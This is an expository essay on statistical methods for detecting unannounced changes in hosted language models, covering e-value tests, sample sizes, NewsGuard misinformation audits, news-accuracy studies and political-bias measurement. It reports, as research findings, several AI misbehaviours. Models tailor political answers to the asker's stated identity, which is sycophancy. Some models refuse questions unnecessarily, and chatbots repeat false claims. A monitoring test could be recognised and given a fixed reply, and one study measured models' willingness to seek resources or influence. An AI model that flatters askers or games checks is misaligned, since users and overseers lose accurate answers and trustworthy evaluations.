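An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, interpret it in terms of betting. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain request 2% of the time, and a tester suspects that the rate is now 6%. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar. Every refusal multiplies the money by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and every ordinary answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. At the old refusal rate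 this bet is exactly fair:

0.02 × (0.06/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1

Five refusals in 60 requests would turn the dollar into about $25. A player who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a better chance would make the average winnings exceed the stake. The general rule is Ville's inequality:

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

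For a false alarm rate of 5%, α is 0.05 and the threshold is $20. The inequality holds however long the game runs, so the tester can check after every answer, stop as soon as the money reaches $20, or continue for another month if the result is unclear. If the refusal rate really has risen to 6%, reaching the threshold takes between 112 and 153 answers on average. This assumes that the tester knows the old rate exactly. Estimating it from saved answers adds uncertainty and lengthens the test.

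Stability Monitor produces p-values, which must first be converted to e-values. *E-values* (2019) gives a family of formulas for this, one of the simplest being e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and two such results in a row multiply to 25, which is enough for an alarm. A p-value of 0.05 becomes only 2.2, and an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.7, which reduces the running product. Being able to check at any time therefore makes each check somewhat less sensitive.

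*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states that e-values can be multiplied only if each one averages at most 1 given everything that came before it. Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would skew all the later comparisons, and multiplying their e-values could overstate the evidence. Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they combine the e-values. A cautious tester could collect a larger baseline and use a separate part of it for each comparison.

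In trials on a self-hosted model, Stability Monitor detected changes of model family, version, server software and quantization at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because each fingerprint added only weak evidence. In live use, it raised an alarm about the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. In November 2025, it flagged almost every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra as a change, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, was completely stable. An alarm at every check probably means that requests are going to a mixture of different machines, which makes "before" and "after" hard to define.

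A sensitive monitor will report real changes even when they are too small to matter. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a tolerance to the betting approach. The test sends the same prompts to the old and new models, scores the answers for a quality such as toxicity, and trains a small neural network to bet on the difference. It divides the winnings by a fixed factor each round, so the network profits only if the shift is larger than the tolerance. With no tolerance, the test detected even the mildest removal of a model's safety training almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5%. Testing a hosted model this way would need saved answers in place of the old version.

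### How small a change a test can detect

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it could have found something. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October, treats a set of questions like a laboratory scale whose resolution the user must know. The questions concern matters such as whether a model accepts being shut down. Kaplan checks the method in three ways:

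- In the *null test*, the same model answers every question twice. The two results should differ only by chance, and for 38 of 40 versions of the models the difference on one set of questions was consistent with zero.
- The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. It equals 2.8 standard errors.
- An *equivalence bound* accompanies every negative result and gives the size of the change that could still be hiding behind it.

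On two of the three sets, with 30 questions in six phrasings each, the minimum detectable drift was roughly 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on how much the model's answers varied. Halving that minimum takes four times as many questions. A better judge model would help little, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested model. Kaplan created the drift by retraining two small downloadable models and did not test any provider's updates, so the method is promising but unproven for hosted models.

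The same 2.8 gives the number of answers that a tester needs in each period to detect a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂:

n ≈ 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 6% requires about 370 independent answers from before the change and 370 from after it (7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016).

| Rate before | Rate after | Answers needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
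| 30% | 70% | about 20 |
| 50% | 60% | about 380 |
| 2% | 6% | about 370 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | about 4,000 |

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare event takes many answers because most answers don't contain the event. With 370 answers, the tester expects about seven refusals before the change and 22 after it, and the conclusion depends on those few refusals.

The modest programme costed earlier asks each question 20 times a week, so for a single question it can reliably detect only large changes from one week to the next, such as a claim that goes from appearing in 30% of the answers to 70%. Pooling five weeks on each side would reduce the detectable change to about 20 percentage points but delay the alarm. Asking about each of 400 topics 370 times a week would take 7.7 million queries a year and cost about $30,000 per endpoint at the same prices.

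### False alarms across many topics

A monitor that tests 400 topics every week at the 5% level will produce about 20 alarms a week (400 × 0.05), or more than 1,000 a year, even if nothing changes. A "significant" rise in refusals on 20 of 400 topics would therefore be expected from an unchanged system.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A topic then counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.05/400, or 0.000125, and the chance of any false alarm that week is at most 5%. With this stricter threshold, detecting the rise from 2% to 6% would take about 1,040 answers per period instead of 370.

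The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, say to 10%, instead of trying to avoid any false alarms at all. The tester sorts the 400 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.10/400. For example, an eighth-smallest p-value of 0.0018 passes because the limit for rank eight is 0.002. If no later p-value passes, the tester reports the eight topics with the smallest p-values. This procedure suits a newsroom that will investigate each alarm anyway, but the stricter rule is more appropriate before a public accusation.

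When several tests all bear on the question of whether the endpoint changed, combining them can be more useful than judging each separately. Dima and colleagues use Bonferroni and also Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test, which gives great weight to very small p-values. The differences are large, as two invented sets of five results show:

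| Five p-values | Bonferroni | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.001, four of 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Five of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.1 |

Fisher's method is best at detecting a faint change spread across all the tests, but it assumes that the tests are independent. Sentiment and vocabulary scores from the same texts are not independent, so its p-value of 0.011 could be too low. Testers should choose the method before they see the results.

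Repeating the queries is only a partial check on an alarm, because the tester can collect new April answers but not new March answers. If an unrepresentative batch of March answers caused a false alarm, comparing new April answers with the same batch will tend to repeat it. Of 20 false alarms, about four would recur if only the April answers were new, compared with one if both sets were new. Testers can avoid this problem by saving twice as many answers as they need each period and keeping half of them unused for confirmation.

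### Repeats of one question

The figure of 370 assumes that the answers are independent, and whether they are depends on what the tester wants to conclude. If someone asks "Should abortion be legal?" 370 times in separate conversations, the answers are nearly independent evidence about how the system handles that sentence. But they are little more than one piece of evidence about how it handles abortion, because a change may affect the answers to this question without affecting the answers to any other question on the subject.

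Spreading the queries over several questions helps, but answers to the same question still tend to move together. If r measures how strongly they do so, and each question has m answers, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten questions asked 37 times each and an r of 0.1, the factor is 4.6, so the 370 answers contain as much information about the topic as 80 independent ones. Asking 370 different questions once each would avoid this loss. Rewordings of the same question are not independent questions, and in Kaplan's data, correlation among the six phrasings of each question raised the variance up to threefold.

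To fix this in the analysis, testers can treat each question as one observation, however often they asked it. They first calculate how much each question's refusal rate changed, then measure the uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. A programme that wants to make statements about whole topics should therefore spend extra money on more questions before more repeats.

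### Where these tests fall short

The most sensitive methods depend on access that providers can withdraw. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which made one-token monitoring there more expensive. A provider could also recognise a test that sends the letter "x" every hour and give it a consistent reply.

Nearly all of these methods also need an API. Chat products seldom let users set the temperature or see token probabilities, and sending 800 requests every few hours through a chat window would be impractical. Testers can still apply permutation tests to saved chat answers, but with smaller batches and less statistical power.

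A test may detect a change that does not affect the content of answers. One of the 37 changes in the log probability study altered the decoded tokens but not the probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Parasail's new hardware may have made no difference that a reader would notice. In the audit of Llama endpoints, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and the difference in accuracy on coding problems, with the MMD explaining about 39% of the variation. Nobody has established a comparable figure for factual or political answers.

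A test can also miss a real change. If a provider added a safety classifier that blocks questions about one election, the reply to "x" would stay the same, so a test that sends only that prompt would not detect the classifier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test does not certify an endpoint, because the result covers only the prompts in the sample.

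A change can also be detectable under some settings but not others. Kaplan retrained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested how often the model declined chances to gain resources or influence. Its rate differed from that of a version trained on correct advice by about one percentage point with reasoning switched on and by 30 points with reasoning switched off. A monitor that tests only the default setting could miss a change that users of a faster, cheaper mode would encounter.

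A cheap hourly monitor is therefore most useful as a trigger for a full round of probe questions, which should start within hours of the alarm because a company may reverse the change, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The weekly rounds should continue even when the monitor raises no alarm, because they can detect topic-specific changes that a one-letter prompt cannot.

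## Changes in factual answers

A statistical test can show that a system's answers changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Judging accuracy requires an answer key, and the correct answers to many factual questions change over time.

### Dated answer keys

Suppose testers regularly ask a model, with web search off, who the president of the United States is. Its training data ends in mid-2024, so it answers "Joe Biden". That answer was correct on 19 January 2025 and outdated two days later, although the model had not changed. Grading with an answer key that has only one answer per question would be wrong on one of those two days.

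Each entry in the answer key needs the correct answer, the dates between which it applies, and a source with an archived copy. It should also give the source's publication date, because a search tool can't find a new death toll before somebody publishes it. When the facts change, testers add an entry and keep the old scores. When they find a mistake in the key, they correct it and rescore every saved answer.

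Even a careful answer key contains mistakes. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles, and had to correct four of them. Others remained debatable. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, but the usual figure of 4,096 km pointed to a different option. A key for long-term use should specify how much rounding is acceptable.

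Four scores cover what an answer says:

| Score | Rule | Example for 21 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the entry for that day | Donald Trump |
| Outdated | Matches only an earlier entry | Joe Biden |
| Wrong | Matches no entry | Kamala Harris |
| Refused | Gives no answer | "I can't discuss politics" |

Testers should record whether an answer is correct separately from whether it is unsupported, meaning that the pages it cites do not contain the claim. For example, the correct answer "Donald Trump" is unsupported if the cited page is about baseball.

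Counting outdated answers and refusals separately, rather than combining them into one error rate, can help testers identify the cause of a change. Outdated answers become more common over time when search is off, but when search is on, they suggest that the search tool is returning old pages. A jump in refusals may come from a new safety rule.

### The prime-number test

The best-known comparison of a model with its own earlier version shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered at the same time through its API. In one task, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose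 from 7.4% to 86.8%.

Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. When they tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that neither version really checked the divisors and that only the usual guess had changed.

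Chen and colleagues responded by adding 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a large drop but much smaller than the original one. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation well. The March result fits it less well because, if the scores on the primes stayed as first reported, the March version must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly. The two studies probably disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, whereas the composites in the revised study included easy ones such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3.

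Another task in the revised study, counting the "happy numbers" in a range, helps to separate ability from habit. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

| GPT-4 version | Without step-by-step instruction | With step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version was slightly better at answering directly, but telling it to work through the problem no longer helped much. On the prime numbers, its average response had shrunk from 821 characters to four. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability (what a model can do) and behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the same capability. They had also acknowledged that this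 is little help to a user whose usual prompt has stopped working.

Scoring rules can distort a comparison as much as the choice of questions can. In one test, GPT-4 had to use a separate program to look up facts in Wikipedia. The share of its answers that exactly matched the correct ones rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for a later version. On a question about two politicians' party, the March version had found the right answer, but the program could not read the answer's format and returned an error. A tester who saved only the program's output would have wrongly concluded that the model did not know the answer.

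Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% went from wrong to right.

Probe questions should include true statements as well as false ones, because a model that rejects every claim would get a perfect score on a list of hoaxes.

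### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tested chatbots on lists of false claims since July 2024. Each round uses ten claims that are spreading online at the time. NewsGuard puts each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from somebody who wants to spread it. Ten chatbots therefore give 300 answers per round.

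According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts sort each answer into one of three categories. A debunk refutes the claim, a non-response neither repeats nor refutes it, and misinformation repeats it, either with authority or with no more than a caveat urging caution. The series began as NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, and its published results include these:

| Round | False claim repeated | Non-response | Debunk |
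|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025 and finds that the rate of repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. The figures are right, but the result depends heavily on which month is compared. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. The table's five rounds from 2024 average 23% and its three from 2025 average 28%, a much smaller increase.

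The main reason for caution is that each round uses new claims, and some are much easier to refute than others. In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots neutrally about a claim that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran, and six repeated it. Across all claims and prompt styles that month, the repetition rate was 28%. The 30 answers about each claim are also not independent. Chance would produce a gap of 17 points in about one in 65 comparisons if the correlation r in the previous section's formula is 0.1, and in about one in eight if r is 0.3.

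The decline in non-responses is much better established. Non-responses fell from about 30% to zero over the year, with only small reversals, and new claims alone are unlikely to explain such a steady trend.

Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain, because each is based on only 30 answers per round. Euronews (2025) reported that Perplexity's rate of false answers rose from 0% in August 2024 to 46% a year later, while the rate for Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37%. Perplexity's increase is too large to be explained by sampling noise in the answers alone, but the two rounds tested different claims. NewsGuard (2025) gave a version number for only one of the ten products, ChatGPT-5, so readers can't tell which models produced the other scores.

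NewsGuard moved to quarterly audits in 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, the ten from August 2025 plus DeepSeek, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, a lower rate than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025. The public page for the May 2026 audit lists the same 11 chatbots but gives no rate.

NewsGuard defends its leading and hostile prompts as realistic because some users do have an agenda. But including these prompts means that the published rate does not measure how often an ordinary user would receive a false answer. The company also sells data for training and safeguarding AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

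A more recent test by the same company gave better results. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while AI summaries above search results did worse. The better results may not mean that chatbots have improved since the audits. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so journalists had had months to refute some of them before the article came out in August.

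### Refusals and errors

A system can make more errors simply because it answers more questions. In this invented example, a chatbot answers the same 100 questions before and after an update:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 82 |
| Wrong | 6 | 18 |
| Refused | 40 | 0 |

The chatbot gives the same answers as before to the 60 questions it used to answer, including the six errors. It now also attempts the 40 it used to refuse, and gets 12 of them wrong. Its error rate across all 100 questions triples, from 6% to 18%, although none of its earlier answers has become worse. The error rate among answered questions also rises, from 10% to 18%, because the questions it used to refuse are harder.

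NewsGuard's audits showed a similar change. Between the two Augusts, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, debunks rose by 14, and false answers rose by 17, nearly doubling from 18% to 35%. Among the answers that took a position, the share repeating a falsehood rose less, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%.

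Whether the chatbots became better or worse depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a refusal. They improved if both are equally bad, but deteriorated if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad (31/17). That threshold seems low for a rumour about an election, since a refusal sends the user elsewhere and a confident falsehood may not. A monitoring programme should publish the results for every category so that readers can apply their own weights.

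Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the shift to companies making their chatbots decline fewer prompts and giving them access to the web.

### How the web changes an answer

The rumour about the Chinese planes shows how web access can change an answer. Social media users shared a screenshot from the tracking website Flightradar24 that seemed to show a cargo flight over Iran. For NewsGuard's June report, *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) checked the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace. The airline, Cargolux, also denied the story. But the Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had carried it, so a web search returned apparently reliable reports that the flights had happened.

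A chatbot with search might therefore have found nothing about the planes on the first day, repeated the rumour a few days later, and corrected it once denials ranked higher in the results. Its weights and system prompt could have stayed the same throughout. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different answers, partly because new debunks have appeared.

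The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots the same questions before and after publishing its own fact checks. Some answers became correct, others stayed wrong, and one acquired a new error, so publishing a correction doesn't reliably correct chatbots' answers. The comparison also can't rule out a change in the chatbots themselves between the two dates, because it had no control with search turned off.

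Access to sources can change too. In February 2026, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers to questions based on BBC articles, according to Suzgun and colleagues, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, so the gap may reflect how far each company complies with those restrictions as much as the quality of its search. A new licensing agreement could suddenly alter a chatbot's sources without any change to the model.

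### Accuracy on the day's news

Public broadcasters have run the largest studies in which journalists judge chatbots' answers about the news. In February 2025 the BBC reported that 51% of the answers from four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) had significant problems. In October 2025 a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found such problems in 45% of answers from the same four products. The six-point drop does not measure improvement, because the first study used BBC journalists and questions in English, while the second involved 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Only the BBC's share of the second study is roughly comparable with the first. Both figures also include problems such as poor sourcing and missing context, so they are not rates of factual error.

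Suzgun and colleagues tested whether chatbots could find a specific fact in that day's news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they wrote 150 questions a day from articles by six BBC services in different languages and asked six models to answer them with web search on. Each question began with the current date and gave five answer options.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
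| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These are high scores for events only hours old, and the companies have since released newer models. But multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers repeated the test without the options on one day in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Researchers who removed the options between rounds could easily mistake this difference for a decline in the models.

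Accuracy on the Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five BBC services. With search off, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. In the main test, over 70% of the errors arose because the system found no useful page or found a related page with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English sources, which give 10–12%. That answer is wrong by the answer key, though it may be a fair summary of another source, so a dated key should name the source of the expected figure.

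False assumptions in the question caused many more errors. The researchers changed a detail in some of the English questions, for instance asking about the six survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the nine victims. GPT-5 answered only 19% of these questions correctly, and Grok 4, the best of the four models tested, answered 70%. The test was small, with 100 questions per model, but the result is another reason to keep the wording of probe questions fixed.

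### Evidence about silent changes

Very little of this evidence concerns unannounced changes. Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI had named. Their results show how much behaviour can differ between versions three months apart, but not that OpenAI altered a model without notice. NewsGuard's comparison over a year can't separate the effects of any unannounced changes from those of new models and the spread of web search.

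Asking the same questions again does not isolate unannounced changes if the product also changes openly in between. KFF, an American health policy organisation, asked three chatbots about the same 11 false health claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. During that time, Google renamed Bard as Gemini, Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot, and both companies improved the products.

NewsGuard's two 2026 audits come closer to comparing the same model, since both list ChatGPT-5.2. But NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) again describes a test of ten claims on topics in the news, so any difference from January could come from changes in the claims or in web content rather than in the model.

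The daily scores reported by Suzgun and colleagues allow a rough check for sudden changes within a fortnight. If a system with 85% accuracy answers 150 new questions a day, chance alone should make its daily score vary with a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points (the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 150). The standard deviation of GPT-5's scores was also 2.9 points. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the expected figure is 2.4 and the actual one was 2.8. Neither result suggests a large change during the two weeks, but a silent change that lowered accuracy by a point or two would not have been detectable. To detect one, a project would have to ask one named version the same questions repeatedly with search off, and none of these projects did that.

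## How to measure a political shift

Testers look for a political shift by measuring features of a model's answers. The four most common are refusal, position on a scale, hedging, and unequal treatment of matching requests from opposing sides. A dated answer key doesn't help with a question such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, because people who agree on the facts still disagree about the answer. The scores also depend on how testers ask the questions and who grades the answers, so a score can change when the model's handling of politics has not.

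### Four measures and how to score them

| Measure | Example | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to write an essay for gun control | Share of requests it declines |
| Position | It answers "rather yes" to a national minimum wage | 75 out of 100, compared with politicians' answers |
| Hedging | Its essay for a carbon tax consists largely of objections | 1 (direct) to 5 (dominated by caveats) |
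| Unequal treatment | It writes three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's | A judge model picks the better answer or calls them similar |

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers three of the four, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in American politics. For *refusals*, a judge model rates how fully each answer complies. An answer that does the task but adds a warning or an apology still counts as compliance. The refusal rates were 9% for Llama 4, 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

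Refusals can distort the other measures. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss political questionnaire and replaced missing answers with the neutral midpoint, 50. The conclusions held with other substitute values, but the same practice could mislead a monitor. If a model scores 90 on every question and then starts refusing half of them, its average falls to 70, and it seems to have moved towards the centre.

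For *position*, Barmettler converts "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no" into 100, 75, 25 and 0. If a is the model's answer and b a politician's, then

agreement = 100 × (1 − mean of (a − b)² / 100²)

A model that answers "rather yes" scores 93.75 against a politician who says "yes" and 43.75 against one who says "no". Squaring the differences between their answers makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones.

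For *hedging*, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* adds the probabilities that the judge model gives to scores of 4 and 5, and counts the response as hedged if the sum exceeds 0.5. The choice of cut-off affects the results. When Anthropic compared its judge with GPT-5, it had to lower the cut-off to 0.1 to align their results. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic also corrected its hedging figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 28% to 35%. Someone who saw only the two figures could have mistaken the correction for a change in the model.

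For *unequal treatment*, Anthropic reports the share of pairs that the judge rates as similarly helpful. This share doesn't show the direction of any imbalance. If a model favours the left in 10 of 100 pairs in March and the right in 10 of 100 in April, it scores 90% both times. A monitor should therefore keep separate counts of the pairs that favour the left and the pairs that favour the right.

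*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. When asked to attack Christianity, the model produced a long list of harms. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to criticise the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead. The paper gives each such pair two scores, one for how similar the tone and framing are and one for how helpful each answer is. A model that hedges everything does well on the first score and badly on the second, while one that readily argues whatever the user wants does the reverse. An update that adds caveats everywhere could therefore look like progress or decline, depending on which score a tester publishes.

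OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a judge to identify answers that dismiss the user's view, amplify it, present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side, or refuse without good reason. OpenAI asks about each of 100 topics in five ways, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. Even the company's own examples of ideal answers did not get a perfect score.

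### Questionnaires and referendums

Most studies that place language models on the left use questionnaires made up of short statements. Barmettler tested whether the result also holds for concrete decisions. He first compared 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss parliament, using the questionnaire from the Swiss voting-advice service Smartvote, and all 66 came out on the centre-left. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 federal referendums and asked them to vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

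On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte more, by 22 points. Part of the drop in agreement with the left comes from offering two answers instead of four, but Barmettler argues that this does not explain why the models switched to agreeing more with Die Mitte. A model's political position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Grok voted no 45 times out of 48, rejecting 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, which looks more like a preference for the status quo than an ideology.

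The referendums are an imperfect test of how models would answer questions about new proposals. GPT-5.4's answers matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 votes, but the prompts included the date of each vote, and some results were probably in the model's training data.

### The asker's stated identity

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models and varied only what the asker revealed about themselves. The main test used the 500 questions from American opinion surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each question, they calculated whether the model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans.

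| Asker | Questions with answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative version added the sentence: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." This moved all six models right of centre on the survey questions, and five of the six on the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz with 62 statements. An asker who claimed to be an academic auditor got nearly the same answers as one who gave no identity.

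A model could read the added sentence as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Törnberg and Schimmel found the same lopsided pattern, though weaker, when they presented the askers as researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at its progressive counterpart. The progressive sentence may have had less effect because the answers were already close to the Democratic end.

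The models' responses also suggest that a bare questionnaire is not neutral. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably posing the questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which option that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of how it produced an answer, but the replies fit the rest of the experiment.

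### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions written by researchers to six models. Schorr (2026) reports in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* that the models had to answer in 30 words, with personalisation off, and that a reporter marked each answer as giving a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions tested.

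| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Post's method has strengths. A person read the answers, all the models had the same 30-word limit, and the Post checked that the answers were consistent. Gemini fitted both sides into that limit almost every time, so the limit alone cannot explain GPT-5.5's result. A tight limit also shows which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, and some users want short answers.

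The table also shows why a single average would be misleading. Grok's average would be close to the centre because its left-only and right-only answers nearly cancel out, but a user who asked one question would usually get only one side.

A later replication, covering GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced the Post's results fairly closely and then removed its instructions step by step. The figures are the shares of left-only answers:

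| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the system prompt, including its word limit, eliminated more than half of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers and three quarters of Claude's. The prompt had also asked for ninth-grade language and told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have encouraged them to argue for one side, though the measured difference was within the margin of error.

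The last row removes questions instead of instructions. It keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for instance, whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The filter is a sensible way to find live disputes, but it also removes the questions on which a left-only answer is most likely, because many Republicans would give the same answer.

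GPT-5.5 still leaned left. Under stricter scoring, 72.6% of its answers to the remaining questions showed at least a slight preference for the left's arguments, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The Post's percentages are therefore a fair description of 30-word answers but a poor estimate of what people get in ordinary use, where GPT-5.5 more often presents both sides but still tends to favour one.

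### The language of the question

Barmettler asked the referendum questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's own texts. GPT-5.4's answers were 98% consistent across the four languages, while those of Mistral's model were only 50% consistent. A monitor that switched from German to French halfway through the year when testing Mistral's model could therefore record a political shift caused only by the change of language.

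Amayuelas and colleagues compared 16 languages and found that language explained about 11% of the variation in the models' neutral texts on democracy and gender, but under 3% on renewable energy.

### When a biased test can still detect change

None of these problems rules out monitoring. Suppose a test's score S is the sum of P, the model's position in ordinary use, and B, the distortion that the test adds. Between two dates, the score changes by

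S₂ − S₁ = (P₂ − P₁) + (B₂ − B₁)

A questionnaire that makes every model look progressive can still detect a move to the right, as long as the testers keep the wording, the language, the length limit and the stated identity fixed. If the distortion stays the same, it cancels out when the results are compared, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still measures weight gain correctly.

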